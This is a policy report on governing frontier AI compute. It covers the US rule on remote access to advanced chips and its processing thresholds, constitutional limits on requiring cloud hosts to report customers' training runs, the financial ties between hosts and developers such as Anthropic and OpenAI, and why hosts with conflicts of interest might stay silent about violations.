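After 2022 the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but they could still rent them abroad. Tan cites press reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the export controls in this way. The rule is "interim final", so it applies while the agency is still collecting comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November 2026 and the deadline for comments is 19 January 2027.

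The central provision is in the export regulations (15 C.F.R. 744.24). A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to re-export or transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they are going to a data centre that gives certain customers access to more than a set amount of computing power. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data centre. The Bureau decides applications case by case.

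The rule also applies to data centre operators. If an operator abroad lawfully bought its chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the Bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence for it. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

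According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents a chip in an American data centre, because the chip has never left the country and so there is no export to license.

### What 12,000,000 TPP means

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance*, or TPP, added up over all the relevant chips. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. (The regulation counts each multiplication with its accompanying addition as two operations.) For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this gives

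989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP.

Like MIRI's measure of capacity, TPP comes out the same with 8-bit numbers. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the threshold. Press reports rounded this to 750. Newer hardware gets there with far fewer units:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
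| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

TPP measures capacity, so the threshold applies whether the chips are training a model, answering users' questions or idle. The threshold is also very low for frontier training. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 days and would need about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶. The 100,000-chip cluster in the example has 132 times the threshold capacity. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule that the government never enforced and has now repealed, would have let a customer buy chips with more than twice the new threshold capacity each year without a licence.

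Under a capacity rule, the host does not have to account for the compute its customers use, but the government cannot learn from a licence application for 758 chips what the customer will do with them.

The rule adds up capacity across *linked data centres*, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if their only link is digital. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips across such sites. On WilmerHale's reading, the rule also adds up the access of all covered companies at those sites, so two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together put a data centre over the limit. But a single customer who rented 700 H100s from each of four unconnected hosts would seem to stay under the limit at each one.

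### Checking who owns the customer

The rule puts pressure on hosts through their suppliers. To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a chip seller should obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to the Bureau. Those checks should establish whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons in Macau or an embargoed country. This test is broader than the one for the licence, which depends on the location of headquarters, because the Bureau wanted to catch companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary to appear less connected to China.

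If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller clears up the doubt. A summary in the National Law Review (2026) adds that sellers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change of use would need one. A host that refuses to learn about its customers may therefore be unable to buy more chips. This gives hosts a stronger incentive to learn about them than the 2024 proposal, which applied only to training runs the host already knew about.

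The rule also requires a licence when someone uses the rented chips to train or supply models for a covered company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A Singaporean developer, for example, may be an acceptable customer but be training a model for a client in China. An ownership search wouldn't reveal this, so the host would have to ask the developer about its clients and decide whether to believe the answer.

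Operators that were already renting this much capacity to covered companies before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. After that they may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale finds this provision unclear, because the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

No licence is necessary if the covered company uses the computing power only for a *commercial recommender system*, software that ranks or suggests products or content. The system must serve only that purpose and must not generate new content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to the Bureau. This is the closest the rule comes to requiring a report on what a customer is running. The report still relies largely on the customer's word, since the same cluster could train a language model at other times. Checking the claim would take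 workload classification, but the published tests of that technique tried to separate training from other work, not one kind of training from another, and recommender systems need training too.

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month who received the chips, how many they received and the chips' TPP. These reports could help the government track where large clusters are, but they don't cover training. Malaysia may require more from hosts, as its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips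 Abroad* (2026). Electricity data would at least show whether a cluster was in heavy use.

### Whether the Bureau has the power to do this

Congress gave the Bureau authority over exports of goods, software and technology. For years the Bureau advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the host sends the customer none of these. It also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the export laws to remote access, apparently assuming it needed the new power. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether the Bureau has authority for every part of the rule.

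The Bureau calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls. The chips remain subject to American export law when they are abroad, and the regulations already restrict what buyers may do with them. Tan, writing six months before the rule, thought the Bureau could attach cloud-use conditions to chip export licences but had never chosen to. The Bureau's legal authority therefore seems clearer when it licenses a new shipment than when it tells owners of chips already abroad which customers they may serve.

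A rule of October 2023 restricts exports of advanced chips "for" a Chinese company. The Bureau now also says that this always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. It invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. As recently as May 2026, Tan described such rentals as perfectly legal. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's statements about past deals "contestable", and a host that relied on the earlier advice would have an obvious defence.

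Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau regulate rentals inside the United States as well, with civil and criminal penalties. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed the current version, but it had not become law by mid-November 2026 and will have to start again if it is still pending when this Congress ends in January. Industry groups and foreign governments have resisted the bill.

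### Cutting off Chinese customers or watching them

The legal dispute reflects a disagreement about whether the United States gains more by refusing Chinese customers or by keeping them where it can observe them. Supporters of a ban argue that it makes no sense to prohibit the sale of a chip while letting companies rent out its computing power. They fear that rented chips help China's military and let Chinese developers catch up with American ones, and they think a ban would give the US government more to bargain with.

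Opponents answer that Washington can use this leverage only once and that using it would push China to make its own chips sooner. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths. Data centres in South-East Asia might turn to Chinese hardware to avoid the paperwork. Nvidia has long argued that access to American computing ties foreign developers to American technology.

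Some opponents also doubt that individual Chinese customers rent enough computing power to matter. This is plausible for INF Tech. Tan considers its 2,300 chips enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. The doubt is much less plausible for Tencent, which signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese host for 15,000 B200s. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 86 days.

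The case for watching rests on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the American government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. A Chinese developer that trains on an American company's cloud may reveal its progress. Tan is unsure how valuable this intelligence is. He thinks Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries because American agencies can see less there, so the value may be modest.

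The November rule may change that preference. Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent inside the United States, and the Bureau adopted that restriction. If the firms do move, the government will have made them easier to watch, perhaps unintentionally. Licensing has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because an operator that applies for a licence has to tell the Bureau about the customer. Earlier, in January 2026, the government tried another compromise, a rule in the Federal Register that permits some chip exports to China provided the recipient screens its own remote users.

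### Laws that regulate developers instead

The main AI safety laws place duties on developers, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of training passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. It must also document the computation and training time, but the Act doesn't require the host to confirm the figures.

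California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, kept much of SB 1047's focus on frontier developers but dropped its duties for cluster operators. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving the last stage of training to another host. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report serious incidents to the state government. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also place their safety duties on developers.

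None of these laws makes a host report a domestic customer's training run. If the developer in the example rented its 100,000 chips in Texas, it would have to comply with the laws on developers, but the owner of the data centre would have no duty to report the run to anyone. The authorities could still obtain the host's records with a subpoena or court order, but they would first need a reason to seek them.

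### How far the American constitution would let a law go

A law requiring hosts to report such runs would probably be challenged in court. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lisa Lu examines the likely challenges under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable government searches, and the First, which limits the government's power to make people speak. She reasons from related cases because courts have yet to consider a law of this kind.

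The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrain a private company that searches customers' files for its own purposes. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as the government's agent. The closest cases concern images of child sexual abuse. American law requires online services to report such images when they find them but doesn't require them to look. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court relied on this difference in holding that Google had not acted for the government when it scanned a user's files. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would have avoided this problem for the same reason, but that a duty to search customers' data for dangerous training would be harder to defend.

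The duty that is easiest to defend in court applies only to what the host already knows, so a host that would rather not report a customer can avoid learning anything it would have to report.

Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has looked at. If a host's classifier flagged a job, the government might therefore need a warrant to examine the customer's data unless someone at the host had already reviewed the same material.

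Lu's distinction between usage figures and encrypted content rests on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The Supreme Court held that the telephone numbers a person dials are not private, because the caller gives them to the telephone company, which records them for its own business. Lu compares a host's usage records to the dialed numbers, and encrypted code and data to the conversation. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption alone does not create a right to privacy.

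Detailed telemetry is harder to classify. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police conducted a search when they measured the heat coming from a house, and inferring a customer's work from power and temperature is somewhat similar. But the ruling relied heavily on the special protection of the home, and a host already takes these readings to keep its machines running, so they are probably closer to the dialled numbers.

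The First Amendment generally allows the government to require a business to disclose undisputed facts if providing them is not too burdensome. Such facts would include the date of a training run and the number of chip-hours it used. They probably would not include a judgement that a customer's model could assist a cyberattack, which the 2024 proposal came close to requiring hosts to report.

Lu's strongest objection is to a law that would force hosts to break their own encryption. Hosts would have to write new software to comply, and American courts have treated some computer code as speech. Apple made this argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question. Courts give less protection to code that merely performs a function. Lu replies that a cloud company's encryption also expresses its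 public commitment to privacy. This seems weaker than the rest of the argument, because a company could say the same of almost any feature it advertises.

She recommends that legislators ask only for objective usage figures and transaction records, which hosts already have and courts would probably let the government collect. She concedes that giving regulators less information may make the scheme less useful, because the figures that are easiest to collect don't best indicate whether a model is dangerous.

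## Who hosts frontier training runs, and is any host neutral?

A duty on hosts would cover only training runs that have an outside host, and several of the largest runs have none. As of December 2026, Google and xAI train their main models on hardware that they or their parent companies control, and Meta appears to mostly do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware. The companies they rent from could easily meter a training run, but nearly all of them own part of the customer, sell a competing model or rely on a few very large contracts.

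### Signed, running and training

Companies announce computing deals long before any chips are running, and usually state their size in dollars. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it published an IPO prospectus on 26 October 2026. Press estimates of what it might spend ranged from $518 billion to $807 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, the two totals aren't comparable because Reuters took the lower one from an earlier, confidential draft, while MarketWatch counted both firm commitments and spending that may never happen.

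Little of that capacity was running. Anthropic's total computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. At the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. An amended prospectus lists $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or that one side can end. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of this by September 2027, according to the market newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*. A regulator can learn who may host a future run from a contract for chips that arrive in 2029, but will have no usage records to check until the chips are on.

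A cluster may be serving users rather than training models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's first-half computing bill, and that training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least 66%. Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides them. The prospectus shows which hosts Anthropic pays, but not how much of the training each one ran.

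### Developers with their own hardware

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, AI chips it designs itself. Its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 described a training run spread over several TPU clusters in more than one of its data centres. Google has also agreed to rent capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. The article doesn't link the deal to training Gemini.

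SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026. In May, Musk said the next Grok was training at the Colossus 2 data centre, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Since xAI and the owner of Colossus 2 now belong to the same company, this training run is self-hosted.

Meta is harder to classify because it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres and other equipment but also has major computing deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. The Straits Times doesn't separate training from serving in these deals. Meta's largest runs probably stay in-house, though some training on rented chips is quite possible.

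Public records on Chinese developers are thinner. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund with its own computing clusters, reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Alibaba trains on its own group's cloud, as the ROME project showed, and may also rent abroad. Tan's account of Chinese customers in South-East Asia, and of Tencent's contract with a Japanese host, suggests that some large Chinese runs have an outside host. Alibaba is a large shareholder in Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. It disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of the company, and it reportedly paid partly in cloud credits.

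### The companies that host OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019 until January 2025. OpenAI then announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres with partners including the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Oracle supplies the chips for the first campus, in Abilene, Texas. In July 2025 OpenAI said it had begun early work there on training and serving models, so Abilene is one of the few rented sites where a developer has publicly confirmed training. OpenAI has also signed large contracts with CoreWeave and Amazon.

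Payments to Microsoft still made up about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. These figures come from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Cost of revenue is mainly the cost of serving users, so the 81% isn't evidence of where OpenAI trains its models.

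In April 2026, Anthropic named Amazon's cloud division, AWS, as its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". Yet its largest minimum commitment is to Google, according to Bloomberg's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, carried in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033, Amazon $110 billion through 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. It has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two specialist hosts, Nscale and Lambda, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

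The prospectus also includes a plan for Anthropic's own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic wants to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. Under the plan, called Anthropic Direct, outside companies would provide the land and power and run the buildings day to day, while Anthropic would lease the computing capacity (UA.News, *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*).

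It may become hard to say who the host is. Forkast describes a financing vehicle that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, with the chip company Broadcom backing the debt. Such a vehicle owns the chips but is unlikely to employ anyone to monitor them. If the building's operator sees only power and cooling, and Anthropic controls everything else, Anthropic will be close to self-hosting even though it owns neither the building nor the chips.

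### What the FTC found inside three partnerships

The most detailed public evidence on ties between hosts and developers comes from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition and consumer protection agency. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on internal documents the companies supplied up to September 2024.

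When the report came out in January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to public reports. Amazon's and Google's shares carried no voting rights. Microsoft had a claim on OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. Several of the agreements also gave the cloud company a share of revenue, which could include the developer's direct sales of access to its models. A host with such an agreement earns more when its customer's models sell well, even if the customer rents no additional chips.

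The developers promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, and OpenAI had committed to spend "billions" with Microsoft. FTC staff call this "circular spending" and suggest it may have limited what the investors stood to lose. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

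The cloud companies' influence over developers varied more. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required the developer to give advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The staff caution that the cloud companies used these rights to different degrees. At least one developer couldn't release a new model through its own service until the model was available on its partner's cloud.

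Depending on the partnership, the cloud companies also had access to model specifications, training methods, customer numbers and confidential financial information. At least one partnership placed employees of one company inside the other, and one respondent described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Another company saw its partnership as a multi-year "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

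A host that has invested in the developer would be a better-informed monitor than a neutral one. Its engineers might know a model's size and purpose directly, while a neutral host would have to infer what it could from telemetry. But the investor got this knowledge through the same contracts that gave it an interest in the developer's success, and it can use the knowledge to compete with the developer.

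The report is a limited guide to particular hosts because the staff removed or combined confidential details. It often says that "at least one" cloud company had a right without naming the company. The staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law. The Commission voted to release the report in January 2025. Ferguson (2025) dissented in part in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, and he became the agency's chairman a few days later. That August, the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

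### How the partnerships have changed

The financial ties have grown since the FTC collected its evidence. Hindustan Times puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic at about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Bloomberg calculated Amazon's stake at roughly 9%, and Amazon also holds notes it could convert into another 11%. Google has invested about $23 billion, nine times the FTC's figure, and has committed another $20 billion tied to performance targets. Its stake is at least 6.6%.

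Both companies have agreed to caps, 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, but each can waive its own cap. Their shares still carry no votes, according to thezvi. This limits their formal control of Anthropic but doesn't reduce what they gain or lose when its value changes.

Microsoft used to be mainly OpenAI's investor and reseller, but it now also builds competing models. In August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, a language model it had trained on about 15,000 H100s. When OpenAI restructured that October, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts and became free to pursue the most advanced AI on its own.

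Microsoft and Amazon have also invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Each can therefore host a developer, own shares in it and compete with it, while also owning shares in its main rival.

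Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have a financial tie to Anthropic because they resell Claude to customers through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Reuters calculated the 2025 fee at about 16 cents on each dollar. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that relying on a limited number of partners and suppliers could lead to conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing power.

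A regulator could not reliably find all such ties by reading company filings. The newsletter's later article, Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compares Anthropic's prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts filed in 2026. Only four of the 18 relationships are named in both parties' filings. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. Even when both parties disclose a tie, they may report different amounts. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differ by $15.7 billion.

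### Renting from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 220,000 Nvidia chips, more than twice as many as in the running example. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" earlier that year. According to Bloomberg, SpaceX had struggled to use the site for Grok because of delays on the links to its other data centres and a mixture of chip types (cited in Constantin 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

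Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to relieve limits on paying users, which would make SpaceX the host of a serving operation, not a frontier training run. But the contract also covers capacity at Colossus 2, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. Anthropic's policy is to pool its chips, so it could move training to either site.

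Under the May contract, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until 2029. A later agreement raises the total to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic, Amended*. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one contract and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX could therefore take back the chips for Grok, but it could also lose the income if Anthropic left.

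Meta may become a host of the same kind. Bloomberg reported on 1 July 2026 that Meta was planning a cloud business to earn money from its spare computing power. It was considering selling access to AI models that run on its hardware, including its own Muse Spark, and renting out the chips directly. Bloomberg's sources said the plan could still change. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told shareholders in May that the idea was "definitely on the table". Forkast has since described talks between Anthropic and Meta about computing capacity as preliminary.

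Shares in the specialist hosts CoreWeave and Nebius fell 10.8% and 12.4% respectively on the news, according to The Standard's *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI capacity, Bloomberg News reports*. Meta is an important customer of both, and investors feared that it would buy less from them while competing for their other customers.

### Specialist hosts and their chip supplier

CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda look closest to neutral because none is developing a frontier model. Their conflicts of interest come from ties to customers and suppliers instead. For example, CoreWeave's main contract with OpenAI includes exclusivity terms that restrict what CoreWeave can sell to certain named OpenAI competitors. OpenAI also received $350 million of CoreWeave's shares as part of their first large deal, in March 2025.

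Oracle is much larger and older than the specialists, but like them it has no frontier model of its own. It does resell other companies' models, and it was one of Stargate's announced equity funders, alongside OpenAI.

All four buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia, which owns shares in CoreWeave and has invested in Nscale, Lambda and Nebius. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy any capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell to others through 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia has also invested in the developers OpenAI and xAI, and plans to invest in Anthropic. When chips are scarce, a host has reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia, which benefits if the largest developers keep growing.

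Outside China, a host would struggle to fill a frontier cluster without buying chips from a company that has money at stake in a developer, even if it switched suppliers. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, is committing up to $5 billion in equity to Anthropic alongside two gigawatts of chip capacity that starts to arrive in 2027, according to Forkast. The other major designs come from Google and Amazon, which are among Anthropic's largest shareholders. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Anthropic.

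### Five tests of neutrality

A host's neutrality depends on the customer as well as the host. Google has a large stake in Anthropic and no known stake in Meta, so its interests differ between the two contracts. The table therefore applies five tests to each pair:

- Does the host, or its corporate group, build models that compete with the customer's?
- Does it resell AI products?
- Does it own part of the customer or share its revenue?
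- Would losing the customer seriously hurt it?
- Does it depend on a supplier that invests in AI companies?

A "yes" to any question counts against the host's neutrality. "Partly" under suppliers means the host can use chips of its own design as well as Nvidia's.

| Host and customer | Arrangement | Builds rival models | Resells AI products | Equity or revenue share | Depends on customer | Supplier invests in AI |
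|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, xAI, most of Meta | Self-hosting | No outside host | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft, for OpenAI | Host owns part of developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, for Anthropic | Host owns part of developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Google, for Anthropic | Host owns part of developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Alibaba, for Moonshot | Host owns part of developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
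| Google, for Meta | Host sells rival models | Yes | Yes | None known | No | Partly |
| SpaceX, for Anthropic | Host belongs to a rival developer's group | Yes | Its own | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, for others (planned) | Host belongs to a rival developer's group | Yes | Planned | None known | Unlikely | Yes |
| Oracle, for OpenAI | No frontier model | No | Yes | Joint project | Yes | Yes |
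| CoreWeave, for OpenAI | Specialist | No | Some | Customer received host's shares | Yes | Yes |
| Nscale and Lambda, for Anthropic | Specialist | No | Little | None known | Probably | Yes |

A host's financial dependence on its customers takes the most judgement to assess. Amazon is due at least $110 billion from Anthropic, an average of about $11 billion a year. AWS had sales of more than $100 billion in 2024, so the loss would be significant but Amazon would easily survive it. Microsoft is more exposed than its size suggests. It said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts. CoreWeave relies on a handful of customers for most of its income. Less is public about the finances of Nscale and Lambda, but their contracts, worth up to $86 billion combined, would be hard for either company to replace.

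Outside companies therefore host most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's training, some Chinese runs, and possibly some of Meta's runs. None of the hosts in the table passes every test. Nscale and Lambda come closest, but they would not pass them all even if Nvidia sold all its investments, because they probably depend on Anthropic's business. Akamai has no frontier model either, but Anthropic's commitment to it is worth more than two years of Akamai's sales.

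Few hosts are neutral, apparently because frontier contracts are so large. Only an enormous host can lose a customer of that size without much harm, and most companies that large build AI models or have bought shares in companies that do. Oracle is the main exception, but it has tied much of its growth to OpenAI. Hosts that have stayed out of AI development tend to be so small that one frontier customer can determine whether they prosper.

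## How could a host's own interests distort its reports?

Few frontier hosts are neutral, so a regulator who relies on their reports needs to know how those reports might be misleading. A host with a conflict of interest might withhold information about a customer it values. It might exaggerate what a rival has done, or apply the rules more strictly to the rival than to others. It might use monitoring data to compete with the customer being monitored. If it trains models itself, it might be lenient with its own runs.

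These distortions have different motives, so a host can be prone to one and not another. Nscale has no frontier model of its own to protect and little to gain from harming Anthropic, but it would probably suffer badly if Anthropic left. SpaceX competes with Anthropic but also expects to collect about $3.1 billion a month from it, so it has reasons both to harm Anthropic and to keep it as a customer.

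Hosts have rarely had to report on training runs, so there is little direct evidence of how they would behave. The most similar cases involve cloud services, online shopping, access to AI models and exported chips.

### When silence pays

Suppose the developer in the running example leaves its 100,000-chip run out of its declaration to the regulator, and the host notices. If the host reports this, it may lose *m*, its future profit from the customer, and *e*, the fall in value of any shares it owns in the customer. If it says nothing, it pays a penalty *F* only if someone finds out, and the chance of that is *p*. A host that cared only about money would stay silent when

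m + e > p × F

Dividing by *p* shows that the penalty must exceed (m + e) / p to make reporting the cheaper choice.

In an example with invented figures, the host expects another $1 billion of profit from the developer and owns $50 billion of the developer's shares. An investigation would reduce the value of those shares by 5%, so *e* is $2.5 billion.

| Invented case | Loss from reporting | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
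|---|---|---|---|
| Host owns shares, weak checking | $3.5bn | 10% | $35bn |
| Host owns no shares, weak checking | $1bn | 10% | $10bn |
| Host owns shares, strong checking | $3.5bn | 70% | $5bn |

A legislature is unlikely to set a fine of $35 billion for a missing report, since that is about a third of AWS's 2024 sales. Selling the shares would cut the necessary penalty by a factor of 3.5, and raising the chance of detection from 10% to 70% would cut it by a factor of seven. But if the host stood to lose far more on its shares than on the contract, selling them would help more than better detection.

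Fines are also limited by what a company can pay. If a specialist host is worth $30 billion and has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected loss from staying silent is at most $3 billion, while reporting would cost it $3.5 billion. No fine could deter this host from staying silent, though a higher chance of detection might.

The formula somewhat overstates the appeal of silence because it assumes that a host caught hiding a violation keeps the customer and the full value of its shares. More likely, the investigation it tried to prevent goes ahead, and the host loses *m* and *e* on top of the fine. In that case, silence pays only when (1 − p) × (m + e) > p × F. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine needed to deter the host with shares drops only from $35 billion to $31.5 billion. At 70%, it drops from $5 billion to $1.5 billion, because a host that stays silent is usually caught and loses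 the money it was trying to protect.

### What the formula leaves out

A host's concern for its reputation can encourage or discourage reporting. Regulators and customers would stop trusting a host that had concealed a violation. But customers might also avoid a host known for informing on them, especially if its competitors had no duty to report.

A host needs its staff to cooperate if it wants to conceal a training run. Account managers, engineers and billing clerks may all see records of a run on 100,000 chips, and any of them could go to a regulator or a newspaper out of conscience. That possibility raises *p* without any effort by the regulator. A host may also fear lawsuits if a model it kept quiet about later causes serious harm, though a customer it wrongly accused could sue as well.

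A host that sells a competing model gains an amount *r* when its customer gets into trouble. Staying silent is then profitable only when m + e > p × F + r. If *r* were $4 billion in the example, the host would report the developer even if it faced no penalty for silence. A regulator might welcome this incentive to report, but the host would gain just as much from a false report until someone disproved it.

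The formula also assumes that the host knows about the violation. A host can avoid deciding whether to report violations by not looking for them, and its privacy promises give it a respectable reason not to look.

### How Microsoft learned what its customer was doing

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported allegations that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). Microsoft's standard terms prohibit such use. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultant. Microsoft disabled some of the agency's cloud storage and AI services on 25 September, 50 days after the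 article appeared.

Brad Smith, who called for know-your-customer checks on AI computing in 2023, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had not opened the customer's content at any point. The reviewers consulted Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the story, including figures for the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

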